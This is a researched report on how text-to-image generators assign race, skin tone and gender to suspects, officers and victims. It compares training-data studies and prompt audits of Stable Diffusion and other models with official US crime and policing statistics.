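# Demographic defaults in AI-generated depictions of crime and policing

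## What a demographic default is and how it is measured

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The prompt "a person suspected of a crime" doesn't describe the suspect's looks, but in a photorealistic picture the program has to give the suspect a face, a skin colour, an apparent sex and an apparent age, unless it hides these features, for example by showing a hooded figure from behind.

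A demographic default is the race, skin tone, gender or age that a generator gives a person when the prompt does not specify it. A prompt is under-specified if it names a role or an act but not the person's appearance, as in "a police officer" or "a crime victim". Pictures of crime show people as offenders, officers or victims, and a consistent pattern in who appears in each role implies something about who commits crimes and who suffers them, whether or not anyone intended it.

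### How a generator fills in a person

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of captioned pictures. When a user enters a prompt, a text encoder splits it into words and word fragments and converts these into lists of numbers. Because of training, phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A diffusion model, a very common type of generator, then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the numbers at each step to move the result toward the kind of picture that accompanied such words in training. Some other systems build the picture piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a range of likely ones.

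This procedure has no separate step for the suspect's race. If the training pictures that went with words like "suspect" mostly showed young men, the noise will usually resolve into a young man. Most diffusion models also have a setting, usually called guidance, that makes each picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, so a 60:40 mix in the training pictures can become more lopsided in the output.

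An image generator starts each picture from new random noise, so the same prompt gives a different person each time. The generator draws from P(image | prompt), and the default is P(appearance | prompt). Testers can't read the default directly from the software, so they estimate it by generating many pictures and counting. Suppose a generator draws a Black suspect 30% of the time. One picture is almost no evidence of that rate, because it fits a wide range of true rates whether or not it shows a Black suspect. The margin of error is about 28 percentage points each way with ten pictures, about 9 with a hundred, and about 5 with three hundred.

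A prompt audit repeats the same prompts many times and counts who appears. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a hundred images per prompt, and the earlier audits it lists range from six to 10,000. Even with many images, the result holds only for the wording, model version and settings tested.

### Defaults, requests and real events

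People often confuse a default with a stereotype the user requested or with a historical fact. If a user asks for "a white mafia boss in a pinstripe suit", the user has supplied the stereotype, so the picture is evidence about the user, and perhaps about what the company permits. If a user asks for Rosa Parks being fingerprinted in Montgomery in 1956, a faithful picture shows a Black woman and a white deputy, because that is who was there. That picture should be judged by how well it matches the historical record, and a more varied cast would be an error.

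A default is harder to distinguish from a request when the prompt hints at race without naming it. Mucher and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles". For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, all three models came close to census proportions. For surnames and places with large Black populations, Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, fell well short of them. A crime prompt that names a city, a gang or a type of offence carries similar hints, and an auditor has to decide whether they count as specifying race.

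### Official figures as a benchmark

A count of faces means little without a benchmark to compare it with. Skew is the gap between the mix of people a generator produces and that benchmark. Amplification is skew that exaggerates an imbalance already in the benchmark. For example, if 93 in 100 real prisoners are men, a generator that draws 99 men in every 100 prisoners amplifies the imbalance.

For a single group, the skew is the difference between its share of the pictures and its share of the benchmark. For a whole racial mix, Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance, TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where P(x) is group x's share of the pictures and Q(x) is its share of the benchmark. TVD runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no overlap. A value of 0.31 means that the race of the person shown would have to change in 31 of every 100 pictures to match the benchmark.

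Official statistics are the obvious benchmark for claims about the real world. In the United States, most of these statistics come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Justice Department. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) counts people serving sentences of more than a year in state and federal prisons. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports on a household survey in which interviewers ask people about crimes they suffered and what the offenders looked like. *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (Goodison, 2022) covers full-time sworn officers. For arrests, OpenCrime, a website that republishes FBI data, gives counts by race, and its *Who Gets Arrested in America?* adds the split by sex.

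| Group (US) | Year | White | Black | Hispanic | Men / women | How the source counts Hispanic people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentenced prisoners | End of 2023 | 30.6% | 32.6% | 23.4% | 92.9% / 7.1% | Separate group | Mueller and Kluckow |
| People arrested | 2024 | 65.5% | 30.5% | No figure | 72.5% / 27.5% | Inside the race groups | OpenCrime |
| Offenders in violent incidents, as victims perceived them | 2024 | 46.9% | 27.7% | 16.1% | 75.6% / 19.3% (5.0% mixed groups) | Separate group, by victim's perception | Tapp and Coen |
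| Victims of violent incidents | 2024 | 56.3% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 50.3% / 49.7% | Separate group | Tapp and Coen |
| Local police officers | 2020 | 68.6% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 86.5% / 13.5% | Separate group | Goodison |
| Residents aged 12 or older | 2024 | 59.7% | 12.2% | 18.7% | 49.0% / 51.0% | Separate group | Tapp and Coen |

Some of these figures are old because newer breakdowns are hard to find. As of May 2026, the series on local officers by race in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Data Sources and Methodological Notes* (2026) ended in 2020. Data USA's *Police officers* gives a later figure for sex alone, with women making up 14.4% of a broader police workforce in 2024. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives no figures by race or sex, and it uses a redesigned survey that is not comparable with the old one. The FBI's newer national arrest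 estimates also lack a breakdown by age, sex or race, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Methodology and Data Sources*.

Differences in how the sources count Hispanic people distort comparisons more than differences in their dates do. In the prison, police and victim figures, "white" means non-Hispanic white. In the arrest figures, the five race groups add up to the total of 6,454,889, so every Hispanic person arrested is counted in one of them. Part of the gap between the 65% white share of arrests and the 31% white share of prisoners therefore comes from this difference in definition. Alabama's prison records list no Hispanic prisoners among 27,181. To correct for such problems, Mueller and Kluckow scale the national records to match surveys in which prisoners state their own race.

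The choice of official figure can determine whether a generator appears skewed. Suppose a generator, given "a criminal" a hundred times, draws 33 people whom raters call Black. That matches the Black share of prisoners, but it is about 3 points above the Black share of arrests, 5 points above the share among violent offenders as described by victims, and 21 points above the share of the general population. It is also 5 points below the share of people in local jails, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics put at 38% in mid-2024. Jail is arguably a closer fit than prison for "a person suspected of a crime", because 69% of the people in jail had not been convicted. The figures also vary by offence. OpenCrime gives the Black share of murder arrests as 58%, nearly twice the share for all arrests. For depictions of police, the figures vary by place. Goodison found that 47% of officers were white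 in departments serving a million or more residents and 86% in those serving fewer than 10,000.

A deeper objection to arrest and prison figures is that they partly record what police and courts did. OpenCrime warns alongside its own charts that heavier policing of a neighbourhood can raise its arrest rate without any difference in how people there behave. The records are also very incomplete, because they leave out whoever committed the crimes that police never learn of or do not clear. Tapp and Coen found that police learned of about 60% of violent crimes other than simple assault in 2024, and of about 30% of property crimes. In 2025, police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, either by making an arrest or by closing the case for exceptional reasons, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Multiplying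 these rates gives only a rough estimate, since the years and definitions differ, but it suggests that police clear a little over one in four serious violent crimes and about one in twenty property crimes.

The victim survey is the best available check on this objection because it does not depend on an arrest. In the survey, Black people make up 28% of perceived offenders and 12% of the population, so policing alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap for nonfatal violence. The disparity is smaller than in prison, where Black prisoners slightly outnumber white ones. That difference is not necessarily all due to bias in the justice system, because most violence in the survey is simple assault, while prisons hold many people serving long sentences for more serious crimes. The survey also excludes homicide, and in 19% of incidents the offender's race was unknown.

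### An equal split, or real photographs

An equal split gives every group the same share. It needs no crime data, so the policing practices reflected in those data don't affect it, and anyone can check it. It also suits the view that a generated picture should show what a role could look like and need not match current demographics. Mucher and colleagues ask whether a model should show lawyers as they are in the United States, where 5% are Black, or show a more equal future. They decline to answer, and note that a demographically accurate output can still reinforce a stereotype. In depictions of crime, the aspirational argument is stronger for police officers than for burglars, because few people see equal representation among burglars as a goal.

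But an equal split can mislead viewers about the facts. Half of the officers would be women, against 13.5% in Goodison's figures, and so would half of the prisoners, against 7%. An equal share also depends on how many groups are listed, since each gets 25% if there are four and 20% if there are five. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let users of their software choose the target mix, and default to a sixth for each of six skin types when they have no reliable statistics. They take no position on which target is correct and ask only that people declare it in advance. That seems right for audits too. Readers can apply whichever benchmark they prefer if an audit publishes its raw shares, but not if it publishes only a skew score.

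Measuring AI outputs against a demographic benchmark is also different from requiring companies to meet it. Mucher and colleagues warn that if a US public body imposed such a requirement, courts might treat it as compelled speech.

Raters can score real photographs, such as those from news archives or image searches, by the same procedure as the generated pictures, which isn't possible with the other two benchmarks. A rater's habits therefore affect both sides of the comparison. If the photographs are the generator's training images, the comparison also shows whether the generator has amplified a skew in what it was trained on. The weakness of photographs is that they are selected, since police decide which booking photos to release and editors decide which to print. If an archive over-represents one group among suspects, a generator that reproduces the archive perfectly gets a skew of zero.

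### Perceived race and skin tone

A generated face belongs to no real person, so it has no true race. Audits instead record perceived race, which is the race a human or software rater assigns. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, put each image into exactly one category, and two members of the team rated 300 of the images themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and the software. For the Hispanic category it fell to 0.463, and most of those disagreements were over whether a face was Hispanic or white.

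Appearance is a poor basis for comparison with official figures on Hispanic people, because Hispanic identity has no single look and is mostly self-reported in those figures. Audit results for Hispanic people are therefore less reliable than those for Black or white people, and any error in them also changes the white share.

Many researchers prefer to score skin tone, as Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass did for Bloomberg in 2023. A skin-tone scale is an ordered set of shades. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and began as a way to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, so it separates light shades more finely than dark ones. The Monk scale has ten shades and covers a broader range of complexions. Software can also measure colour directly in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which L\* is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). All of these measurements depend on lighting. Mucher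 and colleagues asked for plain ID-style portraits, but a suspect shown in a dim alley may well score darker than the same face in daylight.

Dark skin and Black identity are not interchangeable. Many South Asian and Latino people have dark skin, and many Black people have fairly light skin. Among faces classified as Black, Mucher and colleagues measured an average lightness (L\*) of 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. An auditor who counted only faces with an L\* below 40 would include the average Black-classified face from Stable Diffusion but miss the average one from the other two models. The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Stable Diffusion's racial mix was the furthest from the census, with a TVD of 0.452 against about 0.31 for each of the other two, but its range of skin tones was the widest.

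Nizam and Davis score skin tone because it is visible in the picture, whereas nobody can reliably infer race from looks. But auditors can't compare skin-tone results with the official US figures for prisoners, arrests, victims and police officers, which record race and sex but not skin tone.

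## Who appears in training images captioned with crime words

A generator's defaults come largely from its training images and their captions, so one way to trace them is to count who appears in those images. Few developers publish their training data. The best-known exception is LAION, a German non-profit that released lists of links to captioned images from across the web. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-5B has billions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, were trained on parts of LAION-5B. LAION's captions are alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images for people who can't see them.

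Most people in the LAION-5B image dataset are white, and most are men. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million links from the dataset and found 79,902 usable faces. One face classifier classified 57–61% of them as men, and another over 70%. Both classified 50–60% as white and found far more people aged 20 to 39 than an even spread across ages would give. They disagreed about smaller groups, including how many faces were Middle Eastern. The study did not look at crime words, but it gives an idea of who appears in the wider dataset that includes the crime images.

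### Labelling 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled people across the whole dataset, using a September 2022 copy that held about 91% of the original image-text pairs because some links had gone dead. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. The team dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the software's gender labels no longer reliably matched those of human raters. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

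Three vision-language models (programs that answer questions about pictures) sorted three million boxes by gender into male, female, mixed and unclear. The team chose 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labeled the same way, and used most of them to train a faster classifier that could label everything else. The classifier was 97% accurate on boxes held back for testing. In a check against human raters, it never labeled a man as female or a woman as male.

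To label race, the team also searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms tied to seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and white. They took a million boxes per category and kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the boxes in the Black set and 2.7% in the Latino set. The classifier trained on these boxes matched the agreed label about 87% of the time, but the test boxes were easy cases because the team had already removed those on which the models disagreed.

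In a more informative check of the classifier, two people labelled 648 images. For race, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier is therefore almost as good as a second human rater, but human raters often disagree. Raters in Mucher and colleagues' audit agreed more often, but they labelled generated portraits, which are often larger and clearer than web photographs. The two raters here had most trouble telling white, Latino and Middle Eastern people apart, and East Asian from Southeast Asian people. They also confused Black with Latino people, and Middle Eastern with South Asian people.

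If these errors are random, they would tend to hide a real link between race and crime captions by making the groups look more alike than they are, but systematic errors could create a false link. The classifier's Middle Eastern examples came from captions containing words such as "Iraq" and "Syria", and many web photographs with those captions presumably show war. A classifier that relied partly on uniforms or ruins would label too many people in violent scenes as Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues saw their gender classifier rely on clothing in a similar way when a person was mostly hidden. The finding for Black people is probably more reliable than the one for Middle Eastern people.

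### Who appears beside the crime words

The team started from a word list in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), added terms, and removed ones that do not clearly indicate crime, such as "insane". They report 63 words, but their published list has 71 entries, including "thug", "terrorist", "murderer", "bribery", "phishing" and "parole". They then selected the images whose captions contained these words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset.

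Men, Black people and Middle Eastern people all appeared with crime words more often than their overall numbers would predict. The team also had a vision-language model describe each person in plain, objective language, then searched the descriptions for the same crime words. Only 0.1–0.3% of the descriptions contained one, but the rate was nearly three times as high for men as for women, and twice as high for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled white. Some of these differences may come from the captioning model rather than the pictures.

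The tone of the original captions follows a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions on images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The rate for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. This only weakly supports the pattern, because the scoring tool uses a list of positive and negative words that classes words like "murderer" as negative.

Another analysis listed topics that were unusually common in the machine-written descriptions of each group. "Assault" was among the top topics for Black men, and "firearms & weapons" ranked second for Middle Eastern men. But the top three for Black women included curling and volcanic eruption, so individual topics on these lists are not very reliable.

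The main result also needs careful reading because the person in a picture captioned with a crime word is not necessarily an offender. A photograph captioned with "arrest" may show the officer, "prosecution" a lawyer, and "terrorist" mourners after an attack. Some words on the list, such as "battery", "warrant" and "conviction", also have meanings unrelated to crime. The list has no word for police officers or victims, so it can't show the defaults for those roles.

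The finding compares each group's share of the people with crime captions to its share of all the people in the dataset, not to crime statistics. If a group made up 4% of all the people in the dataset and 8% of those with crime captions, its share would have doubled, but 92% of the people with crime captions would still belong to other groups. So the finding does not imply that a generator trained on these images will mostly draw Black or Middle Eastern suspects. It also does not show that the captions exaggerate real differences. Most people arrested in the United States are men, so some overrepresentation of men is expected. US arrest and prison statistics have no Middle Eastern category, so that group's share cannot be compared with them.

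### How far the data predict the model

To connect the data with model behaviour, Girrbach and colleagues turned to gender and a much wider set of about 2,600 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" or "client". For each word, they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how strongly two kinds of model linked the same words to women or men.

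The first was CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image. It matters here because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP as its text encoder. CLIP turns images as well as words into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how closely they match. For a word c, the gender bias is

d(c) = (average similarity of c to images of women − average similarity of c to images of men) / standard deviation of all these similarities.

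A positive value means the word lies closer to women. The second kind of model was image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. The team gave them prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aimed for a hundred usable images per word, and counted the women.

A straight line relating co-occurrence in the training data to gender bias in the models fitted well. R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test photographs. These figures are the basis for the statement that direct co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

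The 60–70% figure is an R², which measures how well the data predict which words lean further than others, not how much of the bias the data cause. If a generator doubled every imbalance in its data, R² would be 1, even though the generator had added half of each resulting imbalance. Stable Diffusion seems to push words toward the extremes, and many words that mostly accompany women in the data still produced mostly men. The link is also a correlation, because the team compared existing models and did not retrain any on altered data. The team analyzed LAION-400M, but the Stable Diffusion versions were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which the team expected to be similar.

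The fit between the data and CLIP concerns gender, so it does not show that the same holds for race and crime. The team also tested race but called the results inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-white people. Even for gender, the fit is poor among crime words alone. All of the 59 crime words except "felony" leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but how far a word leaned in the data barely predicted how far it leaned in CLIP. This may be partly because the words are few and nearly all lean the same way, which leaves little variation to predict.

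The evidence on race is less direct. Hamidieh and colleagues had CLIP models choose the best matches for various words from a set of face photographs balanced by race and gender. For "terrorist", the models mostly chose Middle Eastern men. The photographs show little besides faces, so the association must come from the model. The team found the same stereotype in a dataset used to train CLIP models, which is consistent with the models learning it from their training data but doesn't measure how much they learned that way. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion image generators that use CLIP to read prompts also reproduce the way people judge character from faces. In Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, these judgements interact with race.

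### Larger datasets and the label "criminal"

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more training data dilutes such associations, as developers have often hoped. The study compared three CLIP models with the same design (ViT-L-14) but different training data, using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits chose their own race and gender labels, and all wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each portrait, the model had to choose the best of eight captions: "a photo of a human being", four with animal labels, and three describing a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person.

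| Training data | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" | All faces labelled "human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set, 400 million pairs | 20.4% | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| LAION-400M | 14.0% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| LAION-2B-en, 2.3 billion pairs | 77.4% | 41.3% | 9.4% |

The jump for Black men, from 14% to 77%, is more than fivefold. A follow-up the next year, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), ran the same test on 14 models and found that the effect depended on model size. In the large design, moving to the bigger dataset raised the probability of the "criminal" label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but in smaller designs it lowered the probability by 20% and 47%. These figures are probably percentage points, since the rise from 14% to 77% is 63 points.

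Larger datasets do not make every model more likely to label these men criminals, and the evidence that they do so in large models is thin. The 14 models are versions of five designs. Only ViT-L-14 is large, and only one version of it was trained on the bigger dataset, the same version that produced the 77.4% in the earlier study. It labeled 77% of Black faces and 71% of Latino faces criminals, but also 61% of white faces and 28% of Asian faces. By these figures, the large model labeled more people criminals overall than a small model trained on LAION-400M, but its gap between Black and white faces was 16 points, compared with 29 points (66% against 37%) in the small model.

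The forced choice exaggerates the absolute rates, because none of the eight captions naturally describes a plain frontal portrait, which looks rather like a booking photograph. The portrait format can't explain the racial differences, since it is the same for everyone. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, caption wording or model designs could easily reverse the results. They maintain, however, that harmful effects of scaling were hard to avoid with standard choices throughout.

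LAION also accepted a looser match between image and caption for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of captions flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from about 0.30% in the smaller dataset to 0.34% in the larger one. *Data Matters Most*, a 2025 comparison by Zahraa Al Sahili and colleagues, suggests that the source of the data matters as well as the amount. Enlarging the part of the model that processes images reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increased both gender and racial skew in models trained on LAION.

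### Undisclosed data and later training

These counts were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI never specified the sources of the 400 million image-text pairs used to train its original CLIP, and Birhane and colleagues note that little is known about the training data for its DALL-E generators. Outsiders can't repeat the crime-word count for such systems. Girrbach and colleagues found a broadly similar mix of people in CC12M, another public web dataset, so a closed collection scraped from the web may well resemble LAION. But a company can also license pictures, filter them, or replace web captions with machine-written ones.

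Even a full count of the original training data would not show how a finished model behaves, because developers usually train it further. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) compared English CLIP models with versions adapted to other languages, and found a stronger association between crime and particular groups in every adapted model and every language tested. In Spanish, one model's race-crime score rose from 0.26 to 3.39, while its accuracy at finding the right image improved. Further training can presumably also weaken these associations if developers choose examples for that purpose.

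## Prompt audits of still images: offenders, officers and victims

Outsiders can audit closed image generators as well as open ones, because counting the people in the pictures doesn't require access to the training data. Even so, most published audits that include crime roles cover versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all of these audits' crime results concern offenders, with almost nothing on police officers or crime victims.

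### The first audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion generate 100 images for each descriptor in the template "A photo of the face of [descriptor]". They report that "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with stereotypically Black features, "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "an illegal person" produced brown faces.

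The team printed ten images per descriptor, drawn at random from the hundred, rather than counting these faces. They argued that striking examples alert people to a risk better than rates alone do. Random selection rules out cherry-picking, but ten images leave the size of a default very uncertain. Even if all ten showed a Black man, the underlying rate could be as low as about 70%. The paper's figures on amplification cover occupations instead. For example, a classifier labelled 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States.

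Bianchi and colleagues also object to some of the prompts themselves. Poverty is not visible in a face, so any picture of "the face of a poor person" has to rely on a stereotype. The same is true of "an illegal person", and no benchmark would make such a picture accurate. "Inmate" is a better test because prisons publish demographic figures on their inmates.

For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (June 2023), reporters had Stable Diffusion generate 300 images for each of 17 keywords, of which 14 were jobs and three were "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". The article's main text does not give the version of Stable Diffusion. Software averaged the colour of the facial skin in each image and matched it to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the reporters counted types 1–3 as lighter and 4–6 as darker. They judged gender by eye in all 5,100 images, because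 gender-guessing software often mistakes women of colour for men.

More than 80% of the inmates had darker skin. For "terrorist", the model consistently drew men with dark facial hair, often wearing head coverings. Bloomberg compared this with a 2017 government count of deadly attacks in the United States since September 11, 2001, in which radical Islamists had carried out 23 attacks and far-right extremists nearly three times as many. The count is a fair benchmark for American attacks, but the prompt named no country, and a worldwide count could look very different.

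### The "inmate" result and the prison figures

Bloomberg, citing the Federal Bureau of Prisons, wrote that people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. This makes the skew look larger than it probably is, because federal tables have often recorded race and Hispanic origin separately. For example, the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Characteristics of Federal prisoners* lists prisoners in 1996 as 58.6% white, 38.2% Black and 3.2% other, so by race alone 41% were not white. A separate line lists 28.4% as Hispanic. If all of those prisoners were also counted as white, people of colour made up 70% of the total.

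Current figures that count Hispanic people as a separate group lead to the same conclusion. In September 2025, federal prisoners were 35% Black, 31% Hispanic, 30% white and 5% of other races, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*. Federal prisons hold only a fraction of US prisoners, but the white share is nearly the same in Mueller and Kluckow's count, which includes state prisons.

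Bloomberg also reported the inmate result as five darker-skinned people for every lighter-skinned one, or 83% darker-skinned. The gap between this figure and the benchmark depends on who counts as a person of colour.

| Who counts in the benchmark | Share of prisoners | Gap to 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone not recorded as white, with most Hispanic prisoners inside "white" (Bloomberg's comparison) | Under 50% | Over 33 points |
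| Everyone except non-Hispanic white people, federal prisons, September 2025 | 70% | 13 points |
| Everyone except non-Hispanic white people, state and federal prisons, end of 2023 | 69% | 14 points |
| Black people only, state and federal prisons, end of 2023 | 33% | 50 points |

None of these comparisons is exact, because Bloomberg measured skin tone and prisons record race. Many Hispanic prisoners would fall into Fitzpatrick types 1–3, so the true share of darker-skinned prisoners is probably somewhere between 33% and 70%. The share among Stable Diffusion's inmates was above that whole range, so the model appears to amplify the disparity, though by how much is unclear. With 300 images, chance accounts for only four or five points, but lighting could matter more. Dimly lit cells could explain part of the gap if it is 13 points, but could hardly explain a gap of 50.

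The five-to-one ratio does not match prison figures, which show roughly equal numbers of Black and white prisoners. Bloomberg suggested that the ratio may reflect the fact that state prisons hold Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. But that rate is per head of population, and white people outnumber Black people in the United States by almost five to one, so it does not produce a prison population in which five in six people have dark skin.

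### Composite faces from Stable Diffusion XL

Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tested Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 (SDXL), a larger successor to the early versions. They wanted a way to show bias to people who don't read statistics. For each of 40 short prompts, such as "a felon" or "a doctor", they generated a batch of images and kept the faces that looked straight at the viewer. They then lined up the faces by the eyes and took the median colour at every pixel to make one blended portrait per prompt. Software estimated each portrait's gender, its shade on the ten-point Monk scale (10 is darkest) and its expression.

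| Composite | Predicted gender | Monk tone | "Angry" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | Man | 9 | 14% |
| Prisoner | Man | 8 | 91% |
| Felon | Man | 8 | 80% |
| Drug dealer | Man | 8 | 67% |
| Gang member | Man | 8 | 57% |
| Inmate | Man | 8 | 57% |
| Refugee | Man | 8 | 28% |
| Street vendor | Man | 8 | 0% |
| Lawyer | Man | 6 | 48% |
| Security guard | Man | 6 | 3% |
| Judge | Man | 6 | 0% |

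All six criminal portraits showed men with a skin tone of 8 or 9, while every white-collar portrait fell between 5 and 7. Some prompts that didn't mention crime also produced dark skin tones, with "a homeless person", "an immigrant" and "a street vendor" at 8 and "a deportee" at 9. SDXL may associate dark skin with poverty and low status generally, with offenders as one example.

Ding and colleagues report that the type of role explains 59% of the variation in skin tone. They calculated that figure from 40 composites, only six of which show criminal roles, and the number of images behind each composite doesn't make the sample larger. The team also chose the prompts and sorted them into groups, and another reasonable set of 40 could give a noticeably different percentage. The contrast between the criminal and white-collar portraits is so consistent that it would probably still appear.

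Composites also hide variety. Suppose 60 of 100 generated felons have dark skin and 40 have light skin. The median at each point on the cheek then comes from the darker 60, so the composite shows a dark-skinned man and doesn't reflect the other 40. A tone of 8 therefore can't be converted into a percentage of dark-skinned felons. The filter may have removed a typical kind of crime picture, because it discards images where the person has turned away or has no detectable face.

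The portraits communicated about as well as a data table. In the team's survey of 291 US adults, the group shown the portraits and the group shown the table both noticed that the criminal roles had darker skin, and the portrait group spent about a third less time looking. Ding and colleagues warn that a composite circulated without explanation could reinforce the stereotype it is meant to expose.

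Darker portraits also scored higher for anger. The criminal portraits probably account for much of this, since they are dark and, except for the convict, look angry. The street vendor's portrait is as dark as the felon's but has an anger score near zero. Separating the effects of skin tone and role would require comparing light and dark faces generated for the same prompt.

### Skin tone and stigma across three versions

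*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) is a larger study of the same model family that controls lighting better but covers crime less. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL to generate 50 images of each of 93 stigmatised identities from a psychology list. Every prompt specified a front-facing photo in daylight with a neutral background. The list includes having a criminal record, dealing drugs, belonging to a gang, being on parole and being a sex offender.

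The paper does not report these identities separately. It puts them in a group of 20 called "Other", which also includes divorced people, teenage parents, homeless people and people who are childless by choice. In SDXL, images for this group had an average lightness (L\*) of 55.1, compared with 58.3 for a plain "person". In version 1.5 the figures were 64.2 and 66.8. Images for the crime prompts may be much darker than the group average, or no darker at all. A separate group for drug use averaged 57.5 in SDXL, close to the plain "person", and was lighter in version 2.1. That group mixes cocaine and methamphetamine with cigarettes, so it doesn't isolate criminality either.

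Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with dark skin, but their baseline weakens this conclusion. Between versions 1.5 and XL, average lightness fell by 9.2 points for the stigmatised identities and by 8.5 points for the plain person, so most of the darkening was not specific to stigma. In version 2.1, the stigmatised identities were slightly lighter than the baseline. These differences between the stigmatised identities and the baseline are also small compared with the uncertainty in a baseline of one prompt and 50 images. The result for "working class or poor" is harder to dismiss, because its average lightness in SDXL was 38.1, about 20 points darker than the baseline. This fits the idea that SDXL's dark-skinned felons partly reflect an association with poverty.

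A clearer finding is that SDXL's people vary less in skin colour than version 1.5's. The team measured how far each image's skin colour was from the average for its prompt, on a scale where viewers can barely see differences below 5. For the "Other" group, the average difference fell from 9.0 in version 1.5 to 4.8 in SDXL. A user who asks SDXL for several pictures of the same role is therefore likely to get nearly the same skin tone every time.

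### Gang violence, fighting and terrorism

Schneider and Hagendorff (2025), in *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, compared ten models on the same prompts. They chose the five Stable Diffusion models with the most downloads on each of two sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civit AI, as of June 16, 2024, and ran each prompt 20 times per model. They used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, to sort the people in the images into six racial groups.

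They write that gang-violence prompts mostly produced Black people, but their averages don't support "mostly". They give the average Black share across the ten models as 24.5% in one passage and 25.45% in another. Both figures are about double the 12.4% share across all the models' pictures, so the association is real. They are slightly below the 28% of violent offenders whom US crime victims described as Black in 2024, although that survey covers all violence, not gangs in particular.

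Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), the newest of the ten, was the exception. In its gang-violence pictures, 48% of the people were white and 0.42% were Black, which would be one picture in 240. Schneider and Hagendorff did not test why. SD3 also produced the fewest images that their filters flagged as harmful, so its developers may have changed the training data or added safeguards that affected both results. By almost any US benchmark, a Black share near zero is also a skew, in the opposite direction.

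A picture of gang violence can show attackers, bystanders and victims, and DeepFace doesn't distinguish between them. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) has the same problem. The study used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, a newer open-weight model, to generate over 50 images for each of 160 topics, and human raters labelled the people in them. In Stable Diffusion's images, 45% of the people were Black for "negative" actions such as fighting, compared with 16% for "positive" actions such as studying. Flux-1 showed no such gap, with 15% for negative actions and 18% for positive ones. Google Images results for the same prompts showed much less racial difference between positive and negative topics than the generated pictures did, though men still dominated the negative ones.

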